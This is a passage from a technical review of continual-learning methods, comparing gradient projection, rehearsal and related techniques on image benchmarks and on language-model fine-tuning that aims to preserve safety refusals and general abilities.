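| CIFAR-100 | 40.6 | 54.9 | 56.2 | 63.1 | 64.3 |
| Bird photographs | 55.7 | 62.1 | 65.0 | 62.5 | 75.5 |
| miniImageNet | 34.7 | 48.2 | 49.0 | 54.0 | 55.9 |

Rehearsal did best on every benchmark, but on CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet the gaps in the table are no larger than the variation between runs. The gaps grew when the memory held a random sample of everything the model had seen, instead of a fixed number of images per class. With the largest memory, rehearsal with random sampling reached 68.5% on CIFAR-100 and 61.3% on miniImageNet. Rehearsal also took half as long to train as A-GEM.

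Extra memory gained A-GEM only 0.4 points on the birds, compared with 10.5 for rehearsal. A noisy protected gradient seems unlikely to be the reason, even though A-GEM computed it here on only 10 images at a time. The original A-GEM experiments used up to 1,300 images for this on CIFAR-100, with the same number stored per task, and reached about the same accuracy.

Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the difference to underfitting. Rehearsal memorized its stored images completely, while A-GEM still misclassified some of them after 1,000 training samples.

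To find out why memorizing stored images did no harm, the researchers trained a network on one digit task and stored ten images, one per class. Further training on those ten images alone cut accuracy on the task from 85% to 40%, so overfitting was a danger. Training on the stored images together with a second task, which used rotated digits, reduced the overfitting and left accuracy on the first task higher than training on the second task alone. But when the digits were turned almost upside down, combined training ended at 30%, worse than training on the ten stored images alone.

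Rehearsal does better than projection over a whole run, even though a single rehearsal step can raise the protected loss to first order, which projection prevents. In the earlier example, the training gradient is (1, −5) and the protected gradient is (1, 1). Rehearsal uses their average, (1, −2). At a learning rate of 0.01, to first order, this step raises the protected loss by 0.01, while the projected step leaves it unchanged.

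Suppose the damage accumulates until the protected gradient has grown to (3, 3). The average becomes (2, −1), so the next step lowers the protected loss. Projection still gives (3, −3), which leaves that loss unchanged. Rehearsal's correction grows as the old behavior degrades, while projection depends only on the direction of the protected gradient.

Guo and colleagues made the most direct comparison by replacing A-GEM's projection with the plain sum of the new and old gradients. Both methods used the 17-task protocol and the same number of stored images. Accuracy rose from 89.3% to 90.7% on permuted digits, from 61.3% to 64.7% on CIFAR-100, from 61.8% to 79.4% on the birds and from 45.0% to 53.6% on the animals. Weighting the gradients by the current losses added at most another 1.5 points.

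Better retention doesn't explain all of this advantage. On the bird images, both kinds of rehearsal beat single-pass joint training, which reached about 66%. Rehearsal trains repeatedly on the stored images, so the model can keep improving on old tasks it had only partly learned.

### Why task identity matters

In many of these benchmarks, researchers tell the network which task each test image comes from. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, measured how much this helps. They split CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, into five tasks of two classes each and trained a ResNet18 for 50 epochs per task. In the task-incremental test, the network is given the task and chooses between its two classes. In the class-incremental test, it chooses among all ten. The table gives average accuracy in percent over ten runs.

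| Method | Stored images | Task-incremental | Class-incremental |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain SGD | None | 61.0 | 19.6 |
| A-GEM | 200 | 83.9 | 20.0 |
| GEM | 200 | 90.4 | 25.5 |
| Rehearsal | 200 | 91.2 | 44.8 |
| A-GEM | 5,120 | 90.1 | 22.0 |
| GEM | 5,120 | 95.6 | 25.3 |
| Rehearsal | 5,120 | 97.0 | 82.5 |
| Joint training | All | 98.3 | 92.2 |

A network scores 20% if it classifies the last two classes perfectly and gets every older image wrong. By the class-incremental measure, A-GEM therefore did almost nothing to prevent forgetting, even with 5,120 stored images.

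The two scores differ so much because the new data contains only the new classes. Suppose the last task is to tell ships from trucks. Every training image is then labeled ship or truck, so training can lower the loss by raising those two outputs for all images. An old photograph of a cat might then get an output of 4 for cat, 1 for bird, 6 for ship and 2 for truck. The network still answers correctly when it has to choose only between cat and bird, but it answers "ship" when it has to choose among all ten classes.

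In principle GEM should prevent this, because a higher ship output raises the loss on the stored cats. It probably fails because of two weaknesses described earlier. The loss gradient nearly vanishes on cats that the network already fits well, and GEM does not undo damage. Rehearsal trains the network to prefer "cat" over "ship" on the stored cat images, and the network learns the distinction better with more images.

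Buzzega and colleagues propose dark experience replay, which stores the network's outputs along with each image and trains the network to reproduce those outputs. A version that also uses the correct labels reached 64.9% in the class-incremental test with 200 stored images, 20 points more than ordinary rehearsal.

Permuted and rotated digits fall between the two cases. The network isn't given the task label, but every task uses the same ten outputs, so no task adds new classes that could displace old ones. On 20 rotated tasks with 200 stored images, A-GEM reached 81.9% accuracy and rehearsal 85.0%. With 5,120 images, A-GEM was no better, at 80.2%, while rehearsal reached 93.5%.

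Buzzega and colleagues also built a stream of digits that slowly rotate while the classes change, with no boundaries between tasks. Across three memory sizes, the accuracy of an adapted A-GEM stayed between 28% and 29%, while that of rehearsal rose from 49% to 75%.

The mathematics tutor is more like the harder tests. It gets no label showing whether a message needs a refusal or a solution, and its new training data contains only helpful answers. Training can therefore make it more likely to comply with every kind of request, much as the network came to answer "ship" for every kind of picture.

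### Training settings can matter more than the method

Mirzadeh and colleagues reduced forgetting using plain SGD with dropout, small batches and a learning rate that starts high and decays after each task. They stored no old data and projected no gradients. Their reasoning follows from the second-order limit described earlier, in which forgetting depends on the curvature of the old loss and the distance the parameters move.

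Training on the first task with a high learning rate tends to reach a flat minimum, but a high rate also moves the parameters further on later tasks, so it has to drop after the first task. Dropout makes the network learn redundant features, which leaves fewer sharply curved directions along which later training can move the parameters.

The table gives their results after 20 tasks, with accuracy in percent followed by forgetting in percentage points. A-GEM and rehearsal stored one image per class for each task.

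| Method | Permuted digits | Rotated digits | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain SGD, ordinary settings | 44.4 / 53 | 46.3 / 52 | 40.4 / 31 |
| A-GEM | 65.7 / 29 | 55.3 / 42 | 50.7 / 19 |
| Rehearsal | 72.4 / 16 | 69.2 / 21 | 46.9 / 21 |
| Plain SGD, chosen settings | 80.1 / 9 | 70.8 / 10 | 59.9 / 8 |
| Joint training | 86.5 / 0 | 87.3 / 0 | 64.8 / 0 |

Plain SGD with well-chosen settings beat both memory methods on all three benchmarks. The comparison puts those methods at a disadvantage, since they had very little memory and could have used the same settings. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that the techniques can be combined. Still, a low forgetting score for a projection method is hard to interpret unless the unprotected baseline was tuned equally carefully.

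### Selective projection and OGD in 2026

A recent variant of OGD projects only some of the updates. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026) compare each layer's new gradient with a random sample of stored gradients and find the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposites. They apply the gradient unchanged if this similarity is above an upper threshold, discard the update if it is below a lower threshold, and project the gradient if it is in between.

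An accepted gradient can still conflict with some of the sampled directions, because the rule uses the highest similarity. The paper's claim that it can't conflict with any of them would be true if the rule used the lowest. For example, if the stored gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the new gradient (1, 0) has a similarity of 1 with the first, so the rule accepts it although it directly opposes the second.

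The tests used two epochs per task and five runs per method. The table shows percent accuracy after the last task for two of the benchmarks. Both used a Wide ResNet, an image classifier much larger than the digit networks.

| Benchmark | Method | First task | Last task | Average of all tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | Plain SGD | 8.6 | 46.8 | 13.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | OGD | 10.8 | 71.4 | 15.9 |
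| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | Selective projection | 10.1 | 58.1 | 15.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10 tasks | Plain SGD | 17.4 | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10 tasks | OGD | 7.5 | 45.5 | 20.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10 tasks | Selective projection | 24.4 | 26.3 | 26.3 |

On CIFAR-100, OGD learned the last task well but retained very little of the earlier ones, averaging 9.8% accuracy on them. On Tiny ImageNet, selective projection had almost the same accuracy on every task, but it learned the last task much less well than OGD did, so the similar accuracies don't necessarily mean it retained the earlier tasks well. On three permuted digit tasks, plain SGD averaged 80.3% accuracy, OGD 80.1% and selective projection 79.4%, so neither kind of projection had a measurable benefit.

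These OGD results are far worse than the 2019 ones, perhaps partly because Singh and colleagues define the stored gradients as loss gradients, whereas the original method stores output gradients. The clearest advantage of selective projection is that it needed less storage, about 155 megabytes on five permuted tasks compared with 7,278 megabytes for OGD.

### Does retention level off?

The experiments differ widely in length, and a long run doesn't always include many tasks. The step counts for OGD and Tiny ImageNet in this table are estimates based on dataset size.

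| Experiment | Updates per task | Tasks after the first | Updates after the first task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OGD, five digit tasks | about 30,000 | 4 | about 120,000 |
| OGD, two digit tasks, longest run | about 700,000 | 1 | about 700,000 |
| GEM and A-GEM, permuted digits | 5,500 | 16 | 88,000 |
| GEM and A-GEM, CIFAR-100 | 250 | 16 | 4,000 |
| Selective projection, Tiny ImageNet | about 600 | 9 | about 5,600 |

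In the longest run, OGD kept protecting the old tasks through hundreds of thousands of steps on a single new task. This test is less demanding than its length suggests, because once the network has learned the new task, its gradients become small and the parameters nearly stop moving. Starting another task makes the gradients large again, and the parameters move in a different direction.

Retention falls as tasks accumulate. After the five permuted tasks, OGD's accuracy from the newest task to the oldest was 92.4%, 91.8%, 89.6%, 88.9% and 79.5%. On the rotated digits, the figures were 93.4%, 94.3%, 91.7%, 86.6% and 75.6%. In both cases the largest drop is between the two oldest tasks, so the decline does not level off. On the rotated digits, however, the oldest task is also the one least like the newest, so age may not be the only cause.

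Evidence from longer task sequences is mixed. Yadav and colleagues found that OGD had low accuracy on the first task after training on 15 permuted tasks, while *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* reported modest average forgetting over the same number of permuted tasks. As Guo and colleagues added tasks, average accuracy generally declined under the existing methods they tested, but it held steady or improved when they combined the old-task and new-task gradients according to the loss on each.

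A learning rate that decays from task to task, as in the experiments of Mirzadeh and colleagues, could make retention level off by limiting how far the parameters move. If the rate falls by a fifth after each task and the distance moved is proportional to the rate, all later tasks combined, however many, move the parameters at most four times as far as the first task did. But by the twentieth task the learning rate is about 1.4% of its original value, so the network can hardly learn anything new.

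## Does gradient projection protect behaviors in language models?

Gradient projection can protect behaviors in language models, at least over short runs. Most of the evidence comes from studies published in 2025 and 2026, with runs of roughly 150 to 1,000 steps. Compared with training the same model without it, projection prevented nearly all the damage to refusals in one study and most of the loss of general ability in another. Frozen projections held up well when they protected the inputs to each layer, but could fail within a few hundred steps when they protected loss gradients. None of these results covers fine-tuning after developers switch the projection off.

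### Fine-tuning on data that contains harmful answers

Yi and colleagues designed SafeGrad for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which may include harmful answers. To test it, they built training sets of 1,000 examples, of which 5% to 25% were harmful requests with compliant answers. The rest came from a harmless task, judging whether film reviews were positive. They trained LoRA adapters on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model, for 1,000 steps (ten epochs in batches of ten).

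The table shows the harmful score, the percentage of responses to unseen harmful requests that a classifier flagged as unsafe. SafeInstr, an earlier defense, mixes stored refusals into the customer's data and takes ordinary gradient steps.

| Harmful share of the training data | Plain fine-tuning | SafeInstr | SafeGrad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 34.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 51.0 | 16.7 | 3.9 |
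| 15% | 53.0 | 24.2 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 54.1 | 32.7 | 4.4 |
| 25% | 53.8 | 37.5 | 4.2 |

SafeGrad's score barely changed as the share of harmful data rose. Its accuracy on the film reviews averaged 93.7%, compared with 94.3% for plain fine-tuning. On Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, its average harmful scores were 2.9% and 5.8%, compared with 53.1% and 45.5% for plain fine-tuning.

Yi and colleagues also recorded the harmful score during training on data that was 25% harmful. The score rose steadily under SafeInstr but stayed low under SafeGrad, whose protection showed no sign of weakening within 1,000 steps.

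### How much of SafeGrad's success comes from projection?

SafeGrad uses projection to remove any conflict between the task and safety gradients, but it also adds the safety gradient to every update. The added gradient trains the model to stay safe, much as rehearsal does, so it could produce low harmful scores without any projection. Separating the two effects would require an experiment that keeps the added gradient and skips the projection, which Yi and colleagues did not report.

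SafeInstr is the nearest substitute, because it trains on safety examples without projecting. With 20% harmful data, a version of SafeGrad that trains on stored refusals scored 11.7%, and SafeInstr scored 32.7%. But SafeGrad also gives safety examples much more weight. It adds a full safety gradient at every step, whereas SafeInstr mixes 100 safety examples into 1,000 others, so only about one example in eleven is a safety example. The extra weight might explain the whole difference in scores.

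SafeGrad's score also depended on the safety loss. The standard version uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model and scored 4.4%, compared with 11.7% when the loss used stored refusals. With only ten safety examples, the scores were 4.6% with the divergence and 31.5% with stored refusals.

Adding the safety gradient probably changes the update more than projection does in most cases, because the task and safety gradients are nearly orthogonal. Their cosine similarity was 0.02 with harmless data, −0.05 with 25% harmful data and −0.16 with only harmful data. If it is −0.05 and both gradients have length 1, the task gradient has a component of −0.05 along the safety gradient. Adding the safety gradient changes this component to 0.95 without projection and to 1 with it.

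Projection matters more when the safety gradient is short. If the safety gradient is only a twentieth as long as the task gradient, the part of the task gradient that opposes it cancels it completely, and without projection the safety loss would stop falling. The divergence and its gradient both start at zero, and the gradient grows only as the outputs drift. Projection therefore probably keeps the drift smaller, while the added safety gradient stops it from growing.

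The relevant figure for the mathematics tutor is the 0.02 for harmless data. The two gradients do not conflict on average, so the projection removes little, yet harmless fine-tuning can still weaken refusals. Any protection from SafeGrad would have to come mainly from the added gradient.

SafeGrad needs very few safety examples. Its harmful score was 3.5% with 20 examples and 3.9% with 200. *Safety at One Shot* (2026), which studies how to repair models after fine-tuning, offers a possible reason. It reports that safety gradients lie mostly in a few directions and that the gradient from a single refusal closely resembles the gradient from a whole batch.

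### Building the projection into the adapter

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) protects refusals by fixing the inputs to each layer, as in gradient projection memory. Its method, GuardSpace, runs 520 harmful prompts through the original model and records each layer's inputs. From these it computes a matrix P that maps the recorded inputs to zero and leaves directions orthogonal to them unchanged.

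Ordinary LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA and trains only the small matrices A and B. GuardSpace uses W′ + BAP instead, where W′ is W adjusted so that the model starts out unchanged. Px = 0 for any recorded input x, so BAPx = 0 whatever values A and B take.

The projection is therefore part of the model rather than a correction to each update, so it avoids the optimizer problems described earlier. Even if Adam rescales the gradients of A and B unevenly and weight decay shrinks both matrices, the adapter still adds nothing on a recorded input.

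GuardSpace also changes the adapters' starting values. A LoRA adapter initially adds nothing, while GuardSpace builds its adapters from the 128 components of each weight matrix that contribute least on harmful prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested the two changes separately by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, 90% of them GSM8K mathematics problems and 10% harmful.

| Starting adapter | Projection | Harmful score | Mathematics accuracy |
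| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | No | 56.0 | 23.8 |
| Least important components | No | 52.0 | 28.6 |
| Zero | Yes | 5.2 | 26.2 |
| Least important components | Yes | 3.6 | 28.0 |

The original model had a harmful score of 2.4% and a mathematics accuracy of 13.8%. Projection alone reduced the harmful score from 56.0% to 5.2%, and the model still learned the mathematics. This comparison is the clearest evidence that projection can preserve refusals, because it involves no added safety gradient.

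When the training data contained only harmless mathematics, the harmful score was 8.8% under LoRA and 2.8% under GuardSpace. Plain fine-tuning did less damage in that case, so the projection had less damage to prevent.

The test used harmful requests that the projection had not seen, and protection extended to them only when P covered enough examples. The harmful score was 24.8% with 120 prompts, but stayed between 4% and 6% with more than about 220. For SafeGrad, 20 examples were enough, perhaps because gradient directions are more similar across refusals than the inputs to every layer are.

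As with the tutor's hundred stored refusals, the protection is unlikely to be exact even on the recorded prompts. At 20 tokens each, the prompts would give every layer 10,400 inputs. Most layers in this model have only 4,096 input dimensions, so P presumably ignores directions in which the inputs vary very little.

Zhang and colleagues also trained adapters for eight epochs, with and without P, and measured how often the model complied with another set of harmful requests. With P, compliance stayed near its lowest possible level throughout. Without P, it rose past 20% after six or seven epochs, which would be 750 to 875 steps if they used the same batch size as for their LoRA baseline. A shorter experiment would have missed much of the difference.

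Some methods with similar names restrict updates in the opposite way. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Safe LoRA replaces a finished LoRA update with its projection onto the safety subspace if the two differ too much. AsFT penalizes the part of each update orthogonal to the weight difference between the aligned and unaligned models.

Safe LoRA and AsFT both keep movement along the safety direction and suppress movement orthogonal to it, so their results are not evidence about orthogonal training. On the mathematics test with 10% harmful data, Zhang and colleagues measured harmful scores of 36.0% for Safe LoRA and 14.4% for AsFT.

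### Protecting general abilities during safety training

Sun and colleagues' method, OGPSA, protects a model's general abilities while it learns to refuse. The only directions it removes from each update are the loss gradients on two sets of 200 examples, one of helpful answers and one of truthful answers. OGPSA refreshes both directions every 30 steps during supervised fine-tuning and every 5 steps during direct preference optimization. It does not add the protected gradients to the update, so comparing it with ordinary training isolates the effect of the projection.

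The table shows the scores after both kinds of training, done one after the other. The general tests measure factual knowledge (SimpleQA, GPQA, MMLU), instruction following (IFEval), helpfulness and honesty (HHH), and robustness to altered text (AdvGLUE). WildChat and StrongReject measure safety. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Test | Qwen, original | Qwen, no projection | Qwen, OGPSA | Llama, original | Llama, no projection | Llama, OGPSA |
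| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| AdvGLUE | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 | 46.3 | 34.5 | 43.7 |
| Average of all six general tests | 56.9 | 51.8 | 55.0 | 49.3 | 43.1 | 47.9 |
| WildChat | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| StrongReject | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |

Sun and colleagues summarize their results as an average gain, the mean percentage change over ten tests. OGPSA raised it from 33.98% to 42.74% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.74% to 32.98% on Llama3.1-8B. These figures depend heavily on SimpleQA. Because Qwen starts at 3.33% on this test, losing 2.8 points counts as a fall of 84%. SimpleQA alone accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points by which Qwen's average gain rose. On Llama it accounts for more than the whole rise, since the other nine tests together lowered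 the average gain. Sun and colleagues advise reading the average together with the individual scores.

A plain average of the six general tests is less sensitive to this. Unprotected training lowered that average by 5.1 points for Qwen and 6.3 for Llama, while OGPSA lowered it by 1.9 and 1.4. The projection prevented about 63% of the loss on Qwen and 77% on Llama. Llama also learned less safety with the projection, and its refusal rate on WildChat's toxic requests was 13.6 points lower.

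The choice of protected directions clearly affected the results. In preference training on Qwen, protecting only the helpfulness gradient left the SimpleQA score at 1.9%, while protecting only the truthfulness gradient kept it at 3.2%. Protecting both gave 3.4% and better instruction following than protecting either alone.

In supervised training, a gradient from 200 mathematics problems also protected performance on SimpleQA, a trivia benchmark, where the final score was 3.4% instead of 0.8%. The reason is unclear. Safety training may make the model reluctant to answer questions of any kind, and protecting its performance on questions with definite answers may counteract this.

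Sun and colleagues also tried gradient projection memory in supervised training on Qwen. It raised the IFEval score from 57.3% to 61.9%, close to OGPSA's 63.0%, but raised SimpleQA only from 0.8% to 1.1%. General knowledge involves much more varied inputs than refusals, so a small sample of layer inputs may cover it poorly.

The earlier comparison of refresh intervals showed that OGPSA's frozen directions gave little or no protection on SimpleQA, whereas GuardSpace's frozen projection remained protective through eight epochs. The two methods protect different behaviors, but their results fit the theory that frozen loss gradients go out of date while protected layer inputs do not.

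The warning from Springer and colleagues about fixed projections therefore has less force against one that protects layer inputs, provided it covers them well.

Besides the first-order approximation, Sun and colleagues list two limitations of their method. It needs reference data that covers the abilities to preserve, and it adds some computation when training runs on many machines.

### Safety training by reinforcement learning

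Supervised fine-tuning uses training answers fixed in advance, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, another program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) combines reinforcement learning with projection. A safety classifier provides the scores, and the projection protects general abilities.

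The method, NSPO, records the inputs to each layer on 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and coding. It computes a projection once, from the original model, and uses it to remove the main directions of these inputs from every update.

NSPO builds on GRPO, a standard algorithm that protects the model's old behavior by penalizing Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. NSPO replaces this penalty with projection. Niu and colleagues compared NSPO with two versions of GRPO, one with the penalty and one without. GRPO without the penalty made the model much safer, but the model lost a good deal of general ability. Adding the penalty preserved its abilities but blocked much of the safety training. NSPO made the model safe and preserved nearly all of its abilities. NSPO differs from GRPO without the penalty only in the projection, so comparing the two isolates the projection's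 effect.

On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, NSPO lowered the rate of harmful responses from 13.8% to 0.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 7.5% to 0.2% for Llama3-8B. GSM8K accuracy rose slightly for both models. Across seven general tests, the largest drop was 2.9 points, in Llama's instruction following.

The protection restricted what the model could learn. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000, general abilities improved but safety got worse, because the projection left fewer free directions.

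NSPO moved the weights further than GRPO did, with or without the penalty. On general prompts, however, it changed the model's activations about as much as GRPO with the penalty did, and less than GRPO without it. One would expect this from a method that restricts the direction in which the weights move rather than the distance. But the comparison of activations relies only on t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional data in two dimensions and can distort distances.

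The training was short, with one pass over 11,000 prompts, or 40% of the dataset. Niu and colleagues found almost no difference between using 40% of the data and all of it. Each step took 85 seconds on Llama and 102 on Qwen, and experiments took about four hours on average, which suggests 140 to 170 steps. The experiments therefore don't show how well the projection would work in reinforcement learning that keeps improving the model for thousands of steps.

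### Eight image tasks in a row

Hu and Zhou (2026), in *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning*, tested projection over a longer series, training LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on eight tasks in turn. The language model stays fixed and each task gets its own small module, so the older modules can't degrade. The projection protects only the two-layer network that all the tasks share, which converts image features into input for the language model.

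After each task, the method updates its record of the inputs to both layers and protects the directions that account for 99% of the inputs' total squared length. The table lists accuracy at the end of training, with the tasks in the order the model learned them.

| Task | With projection | Without projection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ScienceQA | 70.7 | 69.9 |
| TextVQA | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet | 94.2 | 83.6 |
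| GQA | 61.4 | 61.5 |
| VizWiz | 54.4 | 49.8 |
| Grounding | 67.9 | 65.4 |
| VQAv2 | 66.5 | 67.4 |
| OCR-VQA | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Average | 67.5 | 64.9 |

Projection raised the average by 2.6 points, and half of that came from ImageNet, an object recognition test. The last two tasks did slightly better without projection, as expected if projection restricts new learning. The benefit of projection did not grow with a task's age, since the oldest task gained less than a point. Hu and Zhou say that projection reduces interference between tasks but does not eliminate forgetting.

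This experiment is probably the longest of the five, since one pass through eight datasets of this kind should take more than 10,000 steps at 32 examples per step. But the protected network is only a small part of the model, so the result provides little evidence about training that changes the language model's own weights.

### Does projection prevent damage or only slow it?

A method can appear to protect a behavior just by slowing training. If it halves the effective learning rate, the model will have lost less of the behavior after 1,000 steps, but it will also have learned less of the new task. By the time it has learned the task as well as it would have without the method, it may have lost just as much of the behavior.

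*The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* (ICML 2026) reports that during fine-tuning on a narrow task, the task loss and the model's broader performance followed a shared curve, a pattern the paper calls trajectory lock-in. Many stabilizing methods mainly changed how fast training moved along this curve. Runs in which the parameters moved similar distances could still end with very different broad performance.

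Runs left the curve only when their updates shifted toward directions where the loss has lower curvature, and they then had better broad performance at the same level of training performance. Projection also changes the direction of the updates, so it could have the same effect, but only if it removes the damaging directions. Testing this requires comparing runs that have learned the new task equally well, rather than runs with equal numbers of steps.

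GuardSpace does well in such a comparison. With its usual starting adapters, mathematics accuracy was 28.0% with projection and 28.6% without, while the harmful score was 3.6% with projection and 52.0% without. Accuracy is only a rough substitute for training loss, but the two runs evidently learned about the same amount of mathematics, so slower learning can't explain such a large difference in harmful scores.

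In OGPSA's experiments on Qwen, the projected and unprojected models ended with similar safety scores, but the projected one kept 3.2 more points of general ability. On Llama, the projected model was less safe, so part of its advantage in general ability may come from having learned less.

An earlier stage of Llama's training allows a rough check. After supervised fine-tuning alone, without projection, Llama refused 50.0% of the WildChat requests and averaged 47.0 on the general tests. With projection and both kinds of training, it refused 45.8% and averaged 47.9. At these comparable refusal rates, projection's advantage on the general tests shrinks from 4.9 points to about one. The runs were trained differently, so the comparison is imperfect, but the result is close to what we would expect from lock-in.

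### How long were the runs?

The step counts for GuardSpace, NSPO and the image tasks in this table are estimates.

| Study | What it protects | How it projects | When it measures the directions | Steps | Retention tracked during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yi and colleagues (SafeGrad) | Refusals | Against one loss gradient, on conflict | Every step | 1,000 | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues (GuardSpace) | Refusals | Against layer inputs | Once | About 1,000 | Yes |
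| Sun and colleagues (OGPSA) | General abilities | Against two loss gradients | Every 5 or 30 steps | About 312 | No |
| Niu and colleagues (NSPO) | General abilities | Against layer inputs | Once | About 150 | No |
| Hu and Zhou | Earlier image tasks | Against layer inputs | After each task | Over 10,000 | After each task |

GuardSpace, NSPO and the image experiment protect layer inputs. SafeGrad uses a loss gradient but also trains on the safety examples. That leaves OGPSA as the only direct test of first-order loss-gradient projection, and its longest sequence has about 312 steps.

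These runs took few steps and also moved the parameters only a short distance. OGPSA and NSPO used a learning rate of 0.000001. Adam typically moves each parameter by no more than about the learning rate per step, so if the runs used Adam, 312 steps would move a parameter by at most about 0.0003. The errors from curvature and outdated directions grow with distance, so they had little chance to build up. Even so, OGPSA's frozen directions had already stopped protecting factual recall.

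SafeGrad and GuardSpace each made about ten passes or fewer over the same 1,000 examples. Training probably slowed once the model had fitted those examples, as in the longest OGD run, so a thousand steps on new data would be a harder test.

A score at the end of training can't show whether the loss of a behavior has levelled off or is still growing. The two studies that tracked refusals over time found flat curves under protection, which is encouraging, but a protected model that looks stable after 1,000 steps could still fail later. In the GuardSpace experiment, even the unprotected model's compliance surged only after six or seven epochs.

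All five studies kept their protection on until the end of training, so none tests later fine-tuning without it. For example, once a company merges the GuardSpace adapter into the weights, P no longer restricts updates, and an ordinary update can change how every layer responds to a harmful prompt.

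## What corrects the drift that orthogonality leaves?

The most direct correction is a restoring step, which measures how far the protected outputs have moved and pushes them back. Rehearsal and penalties on output changes do this more gently and also counteract damage from outdated directions and the optimizer. Methods that use curvature either steer training away from damaging directions or repair the model afterwards. Most of these corrections depend on a sample of the old behavior, so developers still need to test the model on prompts outside that sample.

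### Returning to the surface

The problem is older than deep learning. In 1961 J. B. Rosen published a gradient projection method for reducing one function while holding others at fixed values, even when those others are nonlinear. Blauth and Leithäuser (2024), in *Enforcing Mesh Quality Constraints in Shape Optimization with a Gradient Projection Method*, use it to improve the shape of an object without distorting the grid of cells in their simulation. Each iteration has three parts:

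1. Project the planned step so that it is tangent to the surface where the constraints hold, and take it.
2. The surface is curved, so the step ends slightly off it. Return to the surface with Newton's method, which repeatedly solves a linear approximation of the constraints.
3. If the new point violates some other constraint, shorten the step and try again.

Training with orthogonal gradients uses only the first part. On the earlier parabola, the second part is a correction that sets y to x²/2 after each move. With a recomputed direction, each step misses by s²/2 = 0.00005, and the correction removes that error. At x = 10 the error is therefore still at most 0.00005, compared with 0.05 without the correction. The correction even makes a frozen direction usable. Near x = 10, a frozen step misses by about 0.1 before the correction, whereas without any corrections the error has grown to 50.

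Researchers in the 1970s merged the two moves into one update by adding a restoring term to the projected step (Goyens and Feppon, 2026, *The Riemannian Landing Method*). For a single protected output with error f, this term is −(f/|∇f|²)∇f. It cancels the existing error to first order, so on the parabola only the error from the latest step, about 0.00005, remains.

With many outputs, computing the restoring term requires solving a system of equations with one unknown per output. For the tutor's 5,000 refusal tokens, that means computing 5,000 gradients at every step. The 2022 landing method replaces this term with −∇(½f²), summing the squared errors over the outputs when there are several. This replacement takes a single backward pass, although the projection still requires the separate gradients.

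A partial correction is enough to stop the drift from growing. If each step removes a tenth of the error on the parabola, the error levels off at 0.0005, where each step removes as much error as it adds. But a correction that is too strong can make the error grow. On the parabola, subtracting α times the gradient of ½f² multiplies the error by about 1 − α(1 + x²). At x = 10 with α = 0.05, this factor is about −4, so the error changes sign and roughly quadruples in size. *Local Linear Convergence of Infeasible Optimization with Orthogonal Constraints* (2024) relies on a step size small enough to keep the run within a safe distance of the surface.

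*Orthogonal Directions Constrained Gradient Method* (2023) extends the method to general nonlinear constraints and proves that it converges with both exact gradients and noisy, random-batch ones. Goyens and Feppon mention the method's use in training language models, but the constraint there keeps weight matrices orthogonal rather than preserving a behavior.

### Rehearsal as a restoring force

If the protected loss is ½f², its gradient is the landing method's restoring term with the sign reversed, so training on that loss pushes the outputs back. SafeGrad's update is close to a landing step because it removes the conflicting gradient component and then adds the safety gradient.

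Ordinary rehearsal adds the restoring force but leaves the conflicting part of the new gradient in place. Suppose the new training pulls on a protected output with a constant slope of 1, and rehearsal adds a loss of ½λf², where f is the output's distance from its target. The two forces balance at f = 1/λ, which is 0.01 for λ = 100. The drift stops there, but the output stays off target as long as the pull lasts. If projection removes the pull, the restoring force has to correct only the small drift caused by curvature. In theory, projection and rehearsal should therefore work better together than either does alone.

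The target of the restoring force depends on the method. Training on stored refusals pushes the model toward those answers, while dark experience replay pushes it toward its original outputs. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) adapted dark experience replay to language models by storing harmful prompts with the safety-trained model's logits. The paper compared it with A-GEM, elastic weight consolidation and several other methods on Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, using mathematics, film reviews and code as the new tasks. All the continual-learning methods reduced harmful compliance relative to plain fine-tuning. Dark experience replay reduced it most, both when the fine-tuning data was harmless and when it contained harmful answers.

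One would expect this ranking if undoing damage matters more than avoiding first-order conflict. Alssum and colleagues write that A-GEM's projection ensures that the stored safety loss never rises above its starting value, but A-GEM, like GEM, does not guarantee this over many steps.

Storing outputs also takes much less space than storing gradients. The tutor's 5,000 refusal tokens, with 32,000 logits each, take 320 megabytes at two bytes per number. The gradients of the 5,000 correct logits would take 30 terabytes for a model with three billion parameters.

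### The stability gap

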